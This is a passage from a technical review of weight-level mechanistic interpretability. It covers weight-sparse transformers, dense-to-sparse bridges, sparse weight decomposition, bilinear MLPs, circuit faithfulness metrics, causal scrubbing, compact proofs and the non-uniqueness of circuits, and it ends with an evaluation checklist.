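| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

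The abstract gives 12 to 31% as the share of a sparse model's weights that have a single short description, which matches neither column. The version listed by ICML, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35%, in line with the first column. The second column is safer for comparing models because it excludes weights that pass only because of a lucky sample. Sparse models have a clear advantage by either measure.

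Low scores are unsurprising for the dense models because the coordinates of their residual streams have no special status. Their individual weights also have smaller effects, so descriptions of them are harder to test. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001 passed the stricter test.

In some examples, the individual weights reveal more than a label for the whole neuron would. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights correspond to different kinds, such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. A neuron in the story model appears to detect verbs of speech. It has positive weights for words such as "said" and "whispered", and negative weights that suppress it on "thought" and "believed". But this neuron has 86 nonzero input weights, and the effects of 66 of them were too small to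 measure.

The descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it computes. They also rely on nearby tokens, so they miss roles that depend on meaning or distant context. For one weight in a string-closing circuit, the best function that used only the current token scored −0.98, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. Letting the function also use up to eight earlier tokens raised the score to 0.83. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models. The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than any single pass rate.

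### What sparsity costs

Reducing the number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and predictions better. A wider model has more places to put the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them on average. This is encouraging for larger models, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

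The sparse models trained by Gao and colleagues need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same capability. Graphics processors get most of their speed by multiplying solid blocks of numbers. An H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second this way and about 60 trillion otherwise. Models with scattered nonzero weights can't make good use of the faster method. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement but think sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also lists unstable training as a limitation.

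Less extreme sparsity is easier to scale. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models with about 416 million weights to predict steps in formal mathematical proofs, setting between 25% and 90% of the weights to zero. The sparsest of these models keep about 42 million nonzero weights, or 10%, which is 100 times the share in the sparsest code models.

A small circuit can also be hard to explain if the strength of its signals matters. The nesting signal, for example, has three meaningful levels: outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested one. When Gao and colleagues forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values, performance tended to suffer less in models with more nonzero weights. Maximum sparsity, which gives the fewest edges, may therefore not give the simplest signals.

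Gao and colleagues hope to train a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but do not expect to train frontier models this way. They also warn that complex behaviours would produce enormous circuits even if everything else went well, because each part of the explanation is so small. Researchers would probably need automated tools to interpret these circuits.

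### Bridges between a dense model and a sparse one

To explain an existing model, researchers need to relate its weights to sparse ones. Deleting weights may not help. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned 70% and 90% of the weights in image models, which left circuits with about a third and a ninth as many weights. But the circuits did not make up a smaller share of the remaining weights, so the reduction came from deleting weights throughout the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continues training an existing model until its attention patterns are sparse, but does not try to make the weights sparse.

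Gao and colleagues keep the dense model and train a sparse one alongside it. Before every attention and MLP layer, a bridge translates between the two residual streams. Its encoder $f_i$ turns dense activations into sparse ones, and its decoder $g_i$ turns them back. Training penalises errors in both translations, along with the sparse model's usual prediction loss. It also runs hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other:

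$$\sum_i D_{KL}\big(y \,\|\, S_{\ge i}(f_i(h_i^{dense}))\big) + \sum_i D_{KL}\big(y \,\|\, D_{\ge i}(g_i(h_i^{sparse}))\big).$$

Here $y$ is the dense model's output distribution, $h_i$ is the stream before layer $i$, and $S_{\ge i}$ and $D_{\ge i}$ are the remaining layers of the sparse and dense models. The first term tests whether the sparse model's layers can continue from the dense model's stream, and the second tests the reverse. Each hybrid switches models only once. If each layer could come from either model, eight layers would give 256 combinations, and deeper models would have too many to train on routinely.

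The researchers then looked for a node with a clear meaning in the sparse model and used the bridge to find the corresponding direction in the dense model. In a four-layer pair, they chose a channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. On a double-quoted string, they set the channel to its value for a single-quoted string and transferred the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A second channel distinguished lines beginning with "while" from lines beginning with "return". Changing it made the dense model more likely to end the line with a colon, but the effect was weaker.

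These two experiments show that a bridge can find directions that affect the dense model as intended, but not that the dense model computes those signals in the same way as the sparse one. The sparse weights therefore do not yet explain the dense ones. Like a transcoder, the sparse model is a separately trained replacement, though the hybrids restrict it at every layer. To limit the training compute, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on an important kind of text, such as examples of deception or refusal.

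### Factoring a dense matrix into two sparse ones

Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD) starts directly from the trained weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a matrix by the product of two matrices that have many zeros. Treating an activation $h$ as a row of numbers, they write

$$hW \approx hAB = \sum_i (h\,a_i)\, b_i,$$

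where $a_i$ is a column of $A$ and $b_i$ a row of $B$. Each term is a unit that reads some coordinates and writes to others. It is a rank-one piece like a subcomponent in VPD, but most of its possible connections can be absent.

The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

shows how this differs from singular value decomposition. It is the sum of a unit that reads and writes the first two coordinates and one that reads and writes the last two, with 8 connections in total. Its two singular components instead read along $(1, 2, 1)$ and $(1, 0, -1)$, and have 10 connections. Both descriptions are exact, but the sparse one keeps two local operations separate.

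To fit real matrices, Yan and colleagues record activations on sample text and minimise the average of

$$\lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2,$$

with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries in $A$ and $B$ together. An exact search is impractical. The method therefore improves one factor while holding the other fixed, discards entries beyond the limit, and then switches factors.

The researchers first replaced the $W_{out}$ matrix in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. With half as many nonzero entries as the original, SWD came close to the original loss after seeing a few thousand tokens, while the trained alternatives needed about a million. The researchers then ranked the units by their estimated effect on four tasks, including the two-name task. SWD needed fewer connections than a transcoder or a modified version of VPD to preserve a given share of the task performance. The original VPD loss didn't reach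 the required accuracy in this setting, so the circuit comparison doesn't include it. SWD had the same advantage when the researchers replaced one matrix in a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters.

Comparing circuits by their number of connections again favours SWD, because SWD removes connections. Units in an exact singular value decomposition can read and write almost every coordinate, and Yan and colleagues found that circuits made from them need more connections than SWD circuits. They also report that SWD often needs fewer units than the trained alternatives, which is stronger evidence of a useful division. SWD units can still have many connections, however. In one experiment, the 12 $W_{out}$ matrices of GPT-2 small produced 9,208 units, or about 767 per matrix. If these units had half as many nonzero entries in total as the original matrices, each would have about 1,500 connections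 on average, out of a possible 3,840.

Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices at once caused more damage because the errors accumulated. Yan and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance by training the nonzero entries further while keeping the zeros fixed.

| Model with 26.77 million nonzero weights | Tokens used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| SWD | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| SWD with further training | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
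| Sparse from the start | 2.9 billion | 3.45 |

The token counts exclude the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2, which benefits SWD but not the model trained from scratch. This comparison also keeps about a third of the weights, far more than the most interpretable code models do. The further training rewards predicting the next token rather than matching GPT-2's full output, so the improved model can have a good loss and still compute something different from GPT-2.

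Even for one matrix, the approximation with a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original had an error of 41.5% of the matrix's norm, or about 17% of the sum of its squared entries. A version that uses no sample text reduced the error to 36.6%, but the model predicted text less well with it when few nonzero entries remained. The factors that best match the weights therefore differ from those that best match the model's behaviour on typical text.

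Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the units are not unique and can depend on the sample text, the starting point and the number of entries allowed. GPT-2's stream also has no special coordinates, so a rotated but essentially equivalent version of the model could have dense directions where SWD found sparse ones. SWD's units therefore partly reflect how the model was stored, unless training aligned the coordinates with something meaningful. Weight-sparse training avoids this problem because the zeros are set during training.

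Individual SWD units can still be useful for experiments. Removing one query unit from head 9.3 of GPT-2 small redirected most of the head's attention to the first token on the test prompt. Four of six prominent units in a circuit for comparing years responded to numbers, quantities or measurements. Yan and colleagues present the circuits as explanations specific to a task and a procedure, not as a complete account of the model.

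### MLP layers without a separate nonlinear function

Weights can also be easier to read if the layer has a simpler mathematical form. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study MLP layers that multiply two linear functions of the input instead of applying a function such as ReLU to each neuron:

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. Each output is therefore a weighted sum of products of two input coordinates, and the weights of those products can be listed without running the model. For any chosen output direction, they form a symmetric matrix $Q$, which splits into eigenvectors $e_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

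$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i (e_i^\top x)^2.$$

For example, if the output is $x_1 x_2$, the eigenvectors lie along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and the formula becomes

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

This describes exactly how the two inputs interact, which an attribution on a single prompt cannot do. Pearce and colleagues found interpretable structure in a few eigenvectors in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models, and report that bilinear layers perform competitively. *Weight-based Decomposition* found that weight decay and adding noise during training made the features easier to interpret.

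The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be chosen perpendicular to one another, so, like singular vectors, they can mislead when the real features are not perpendicular. The method also requires bilinear layers and leaves the softmax in attention unchanged. Two consecutive bilinear layers already involve products of four input coordinates, and each further layer doubles that number, so a readable formula for one layer does not give a short formula for the whole model.

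## Checking an explanation against the model

Every method described so far leads to a claim that certain parts or weights of a model produce a behaviour. The easiest test is to remove everything else and check whether the behaviour remains. Stricter tests swap activations in many places at once, or assume the worst case for anything left unexplained.

### Sufficiency and necessity

A circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers ablate the rest of the model, and necessary if the behaviour disappears when they ablate the circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures both on one scale. Let $m(C)$ be the average of a metric, such as the logit difference, with only the parts in $C$ intact. $M$ is the whole model, and $\emptyset$ means that everything is ablated. Then

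$$\text{score}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

A good circuit scores close to 1, and the model without it scores close to 0. If the logit difference is 4 in the full model, 1 with everything ablated and 3.4 with only the circuit intact, the circuit scores (3.4 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.8.

Neither pruning a model down to a circuit nor ablating that circuit is a conclusive test of an explanation. A pruned circuit can reach the right answer by a shortcut that the full model doesn't use, as some circuits from weight-sparse models did. Ablating a circuit may do little harm if backup heads compensate, or a lot of harm simply because removing any large part of a model damages it.

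In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) controlled for general damage by also ablating random sets with the same number of heads and MLP layers. In five language models and on most of six tasks, ablating the circuit did more harm than ablating a random set. But ablating another task's circuit did almost as much harm, because circuits for different tasks shared most of their MLP layers. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks. However, the neurons that recurred on at least half of a task's prompts typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one prompt.

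A search through many possible circuits can find one that scores well by luck. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests for this by repeating the whole search after shuffling the labels within each pair of prompts. If the circuit found with the original labels scores much better than those found with shuffled labels, luck is unlikely to explain its score, though the circuit may still not be minimal or unique.

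### How the replacement value changes the score

Ablation requires a replacement value, and the choice of value can decide the result. Suppose a model's logit difference is $1 + |h - 5|$, where $h$ is the activation of a head outside the circuit. On half the prompts $h$ is 4 and on the other half it is 6, so the logit difference is always 2.

| Replacement | Value of $h$ | Logit difference | Share of the original |
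|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 | 300% |
| Mean over the prompts | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| Resampled from another prompt | 4 or 6 | 2 | 100% |

Zero is far outside the head's usual range, and the mean is a value the head never produces. Resampling uses only realistic values. Its perfect score means that the variation in $h$ between prompts doesn't matter, but the head still supplies half of the logit difference.

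In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue that the replacement value partly defines the task. Mean and resampled values preserve whatever is the same on every prompt, so the two-name circuit needn't include the parts that determine that the next word should be a name, though it would need them under zero ablation.

Miller and colleagues show this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". The model uses the information carried by one connection only to tell positions apart. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling leaves this information intact and the connection looks unnecessary, while zeroing destroys it. In earlier work, three automated search methods that used resampling failed to recover the full circuit, which had been defined by zero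 ablation. When Miller and colleagues defined the circuit by resampling instead, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

They also retested the 26-head circuit for choosing between two names, which originally kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate single connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well above 100% at specific token positions |
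| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower, clearly so only when ablating whole heads |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts | Much higher |

The last change concerns only arithmetic. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 89%, but dividing prompt by prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On some real prompts the percentage was in the tens of thousands. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases too.

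Later work found similar variation. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores from 0.07 to 3.48 for circuits made of learned features. Because the score can exceed 1, it is not a true fraction. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared keeping only the connections that the search selected with keeping every connection leaving a selected part. Keeping the additional connections raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

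Some results stay the same under different ablation methods. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model had to infer from examples that every sum should be one too high. Ablating a group of heads made it give the ordinary sum every time, whether the ablation used zeros, means or values specific to each prompt.

Even a stable faithfulness score doesn't reliably predict how useful a circuit will be for pruning. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, compared faithfulness scores from patching with the performance of models pruned using the same circuits. Higher scores went with better performance on some tasks and worse performance on others, in one case significantly worse.

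### Causal scrubbing

Sufficiency tests usually treat a circuit as a list of parts. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* is a method for testing more detailed claims about what information each part uses. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, treats an explanation as a statement about which activations could come from a different input without changing the behaviour. The test has four steps:

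1. Write the explanation as a graph showing which parts matter and what each one depends on.
2. Rewrite the model so that every route in the graph can receive its own input. This step alone doesn't change the output.
3. Replace every activation that the explanation treats as irrelevant with its value on another input. If an activation is supposed to depend only on whether a token is a name, its replacement can come from any input that agrees on that point.
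4. Measure how much of the model's performance survives.

The usual measure is the share of loss recovered, which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also used for single weights. It is 100% if the swaps leave the loss unchanged, and 0% if the loss rises to its baseline value, measured when the parts under study receive an unrelated input.

In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood's researchers studied a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLP layers. They measured the loss after tokens where induction tends to be useful. The loss was 0.160 in the original model and 0.213 when the two induction heads received unrelated text, so the heads accounted for a difference of 0.053.

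The researchers began with the standard account, in which an induction head gets its keys from a previous-token head and its queries and values directly from the token embeddings. They tested these three claims separately and then together. The standard account recovered only 35% of the difference, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
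| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the other first-layer heads, ignoring how context changes their attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Run four first-layer heads exactly as in the model | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead, treat three of those heads as attending only to the current token when forming queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

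The refinements revealed sources of information that the standard account omits. For instance, some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. They copy the same information from each, so for the queries they can be treated as attending only to the current token.

In every row, the joint result is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate results. For the standard account, that product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. Claims that each look fairly accurate can therefore fail badly together, so an explanation needs to be tested as a whole.

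A hypothesis can score higher by explaining less, so the highest score doesn't identify the best explanation. The hypothesis that recovered 91% runs four heads without explaining them, so the researchers went on to test a more specific one, which recovered 86% (their introduction gives 89%). At the extreme, a hypothesis that permits no swaps would always recover 100%.

An explanation can also recover a high percentage of the loss and still perform poorly. If the baseline loss on a yes-or-no question is 10 and the model's loss is 0.1, an explanation that recovers 80% of the difference has a loss of 2.08, while guessing with equal probabilities would give 0.69.

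Causal scrubbing could also test claims about weights. To test the claim that a head's QK circuit uses only two directions, a researcher could replace everything in the query and key outside those directions with values from other inputs. But the number of separate routes through a model grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the full test impractical. Gao and colleagues named full causal scrubbing as a goal for later work on sparse circuits.

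### Turning an explanation into a proof

Causal scrubbing samples the inputs and the swaps, so it can miss rare failures. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an explanation to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy. The researchers prove by hand that a particular calculation on the weights never gives a number above the true accuracy. They then run the calculation and use the number of arithmetic operations as the length of the proof.

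Running the model on every input proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but the calculation is very long. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof of a bound close to the real accuracy. The proof has to assume that anything unexplained takes the value that lowers accuracy the most. This is stricter than the adversarial masks used in parameter decomposition, because a proof has to cover the worst case even if no search would find it.

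Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head, no MLP layers and 8,320 weights. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The models' average accuracy is 99.92%.

The head attends most to the largest number and copies it. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4, so given 5, 23, 10 and 20, the head puts about 98% of its attention on 23. This can be seen in the weights. The matrix of attention scores for every pair of query and key tokens is almost rank one, with its largest singular value about 620 times the next. Its main query direction is nearly constant, so attention hardly depends on the last number in the sequence, and its main key direction rises steadily with the size of the number.

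| Proof | Approximate operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also bound separate parts of the calculation independently | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace the attention table with a low-rank approximation | 4 million | 67.5% |

The 95.3% proof relies on attention producing a weighted average. Take the sequence 10, 50, 30, 20. If the model is right on every sequence that keeps 50 as the maximum and 20 at the end but fills the other places with only 10s or only 30s, it must also be right on the original sequence, which contains both. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points.

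The shorter proofs give weaker bounds because they take the worst case of each part of the model separately. Suppose one part adds 10 to a score when the last token is A and 0 when it is B, while another adds within 1 of 0 for A and within 1 of 10 for B. The total is always at least 9. A proof that takes each part's minimum separately gives a lower bound of only −1, because it combines the first part's value for B with the second part's lowest value for A. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the second part's average for each token into the first part before taking minimums. Without this step, their 70.2% bound would be 34.9%.

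The step works only because the variation has a known pattern, but trained weights also contain small errors with no obvious pattern. Suppose an error of length 0.1 passes through three matrices, each of which stretches one direction tenfold but leaves typical directions about the same length. The error will probably still be about 0.1 at the end, but a proof that doesn't account for direction has to allow for 0.1 × 10³ = 100. Multiplying out the matrices would show how much the error actually grows, but it would make the proof longer. When Gross and colleagues approximated the embedding, query and key matrices separately, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

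A loose bound therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong. The explanation may describe the main mechanism correctly without accounting for why small errors don't add up, and there may be no short reason why they don't. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior, which is close to ARC's approach to its AlgZoo models. Still, among proofs of similar length, bounds tended to be tighter for models whose attention tables were closer to rank one, so a bound's tightness is some evidence of how accurate the explanation is.

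*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that compact proofs can evaluate explanations found by any other method. The difficulty is writing a new proof for every model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines an automatic procedure based on a crosscoder, which learns one set of features to reconstruct activations at many layers. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ is the largest possible error before layer $l$, the error after it satisfies

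$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \text{error within the layer},$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. These factors multiply from layer to layer. The method gives informative bounds for individual MLP layers of a 33-million-parameter model but not for the whole model.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses software for verifying neural networks to find circuits that provably agree with a vision model throughout a continuous region of inputs, or under a continuous range of replacement activations. The guarantee covers the circuit's output in the chosen region, but not how the weights compute that output.

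### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether the usual tests single out one circuit as the explanation for a behaviour. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that every possible circuit can be tried.

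They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then found an average of 536 ways per circuit to describe its neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's steps should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

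For example, a neuron that computes $a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. It is an OR gate if values above 0.5 count as "true", and an AND gate if only values above 1.5 do. Both descriptions fit every activation. Describing the neuron as a sum avoids having to choose between them, so an account of the weights can remove some of the ambiguity that comes from translating them into a simpler algorithm.

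As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced this number, but only up to four gates. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't leave a unique explanation either. Larger models may behave differently, though Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

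Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 by penalising each new search for reusing connections from earlier ones. On the two-name task, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. Each circuit always scored the right name above the wrong one when every connection outside it was set to zero. Chen and colleagues distinguish these circuits from backup heads because they believe both are present in normal operation rather than appearing after damage.

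Their own necessity test gives a reason for doubt. When they removed the smaller circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between the two names would give. Yet the model still had 1,193 of the larger circuit's 1,289 connections. The larger circuit can do the task when everything else is set to zero, but the part that remained evidently couldn't do it with the rest of the model running.

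Makou and colleagues suggest a less troubling reason why circuits differ. They built separate sets of prompts for an induction task from rare and common words. Running three searches for each combination of five Pythia models and five prompt sets gave 75 circuits. The circuits differed between word frequencies, but connections found with only one set of prompts also helped on the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most conditions were enough to reach at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The searches therefore seem to have found different parts of one redundant mechanism.

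To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Using the same procedure, they correctly found separate mechanisms for the two rules.

Stricter tests can narrow the choice in several ways:

- Testing each circuit on every kind of input shows whether an apparent difference affects what it computes.
- Keeping only connections that recur in repeated searches removes some arbitrary choices.
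- Keeping only the selected connections stops unlisted ones from helping.
- Requiring an account of every internal state, with a causal reason for each omission, rules out many partial explanations. Méloux and colleagues propose this stricter standard but do not show that it would leave only one.

How much an explanation's uniqueness matters depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that two incompatible explanations may both be good enough for predicting or controlling a model. But the difference matters for a claim about how the weights compute something, because at least one of the two explanations describes steps the model doesn't take.

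### A checklist for parameter-level explanations

1. **Settings:** Do the researchers state the inputs, metric, token positions and replacement values, and does the result survive reasonable changes to them?
2. **Range:** Does the explanation work on individual prompts and on new kinds of text, as well as on average?
3. **Controls:** Does removing the named weights do more harm than removing a similar random set, and does it harm this behaviour more than unrelated ones?
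4. **Combinations:** Did the researchers replace everything supposedly irrelevant at once, including in the most damaging combinations they could find?
5. **Mechanism:** Can someone follow the calculation through the weights, including why each head attends where it does and what each nonlinear step contributes?
6. **Coordinates:** Would the explanation still hold if someone rewrote the matrices without changing what the model computes?
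7. **Remainder:** How much of each matrix is still unexplained, and could it affect the behaviour?
8. **Rivals:** Has anyone searched for a different explanation that passes the same tests?
9. **Prediction:** Has the explanation correctly predicted something new about the intact model, such as an unexpected mistake?
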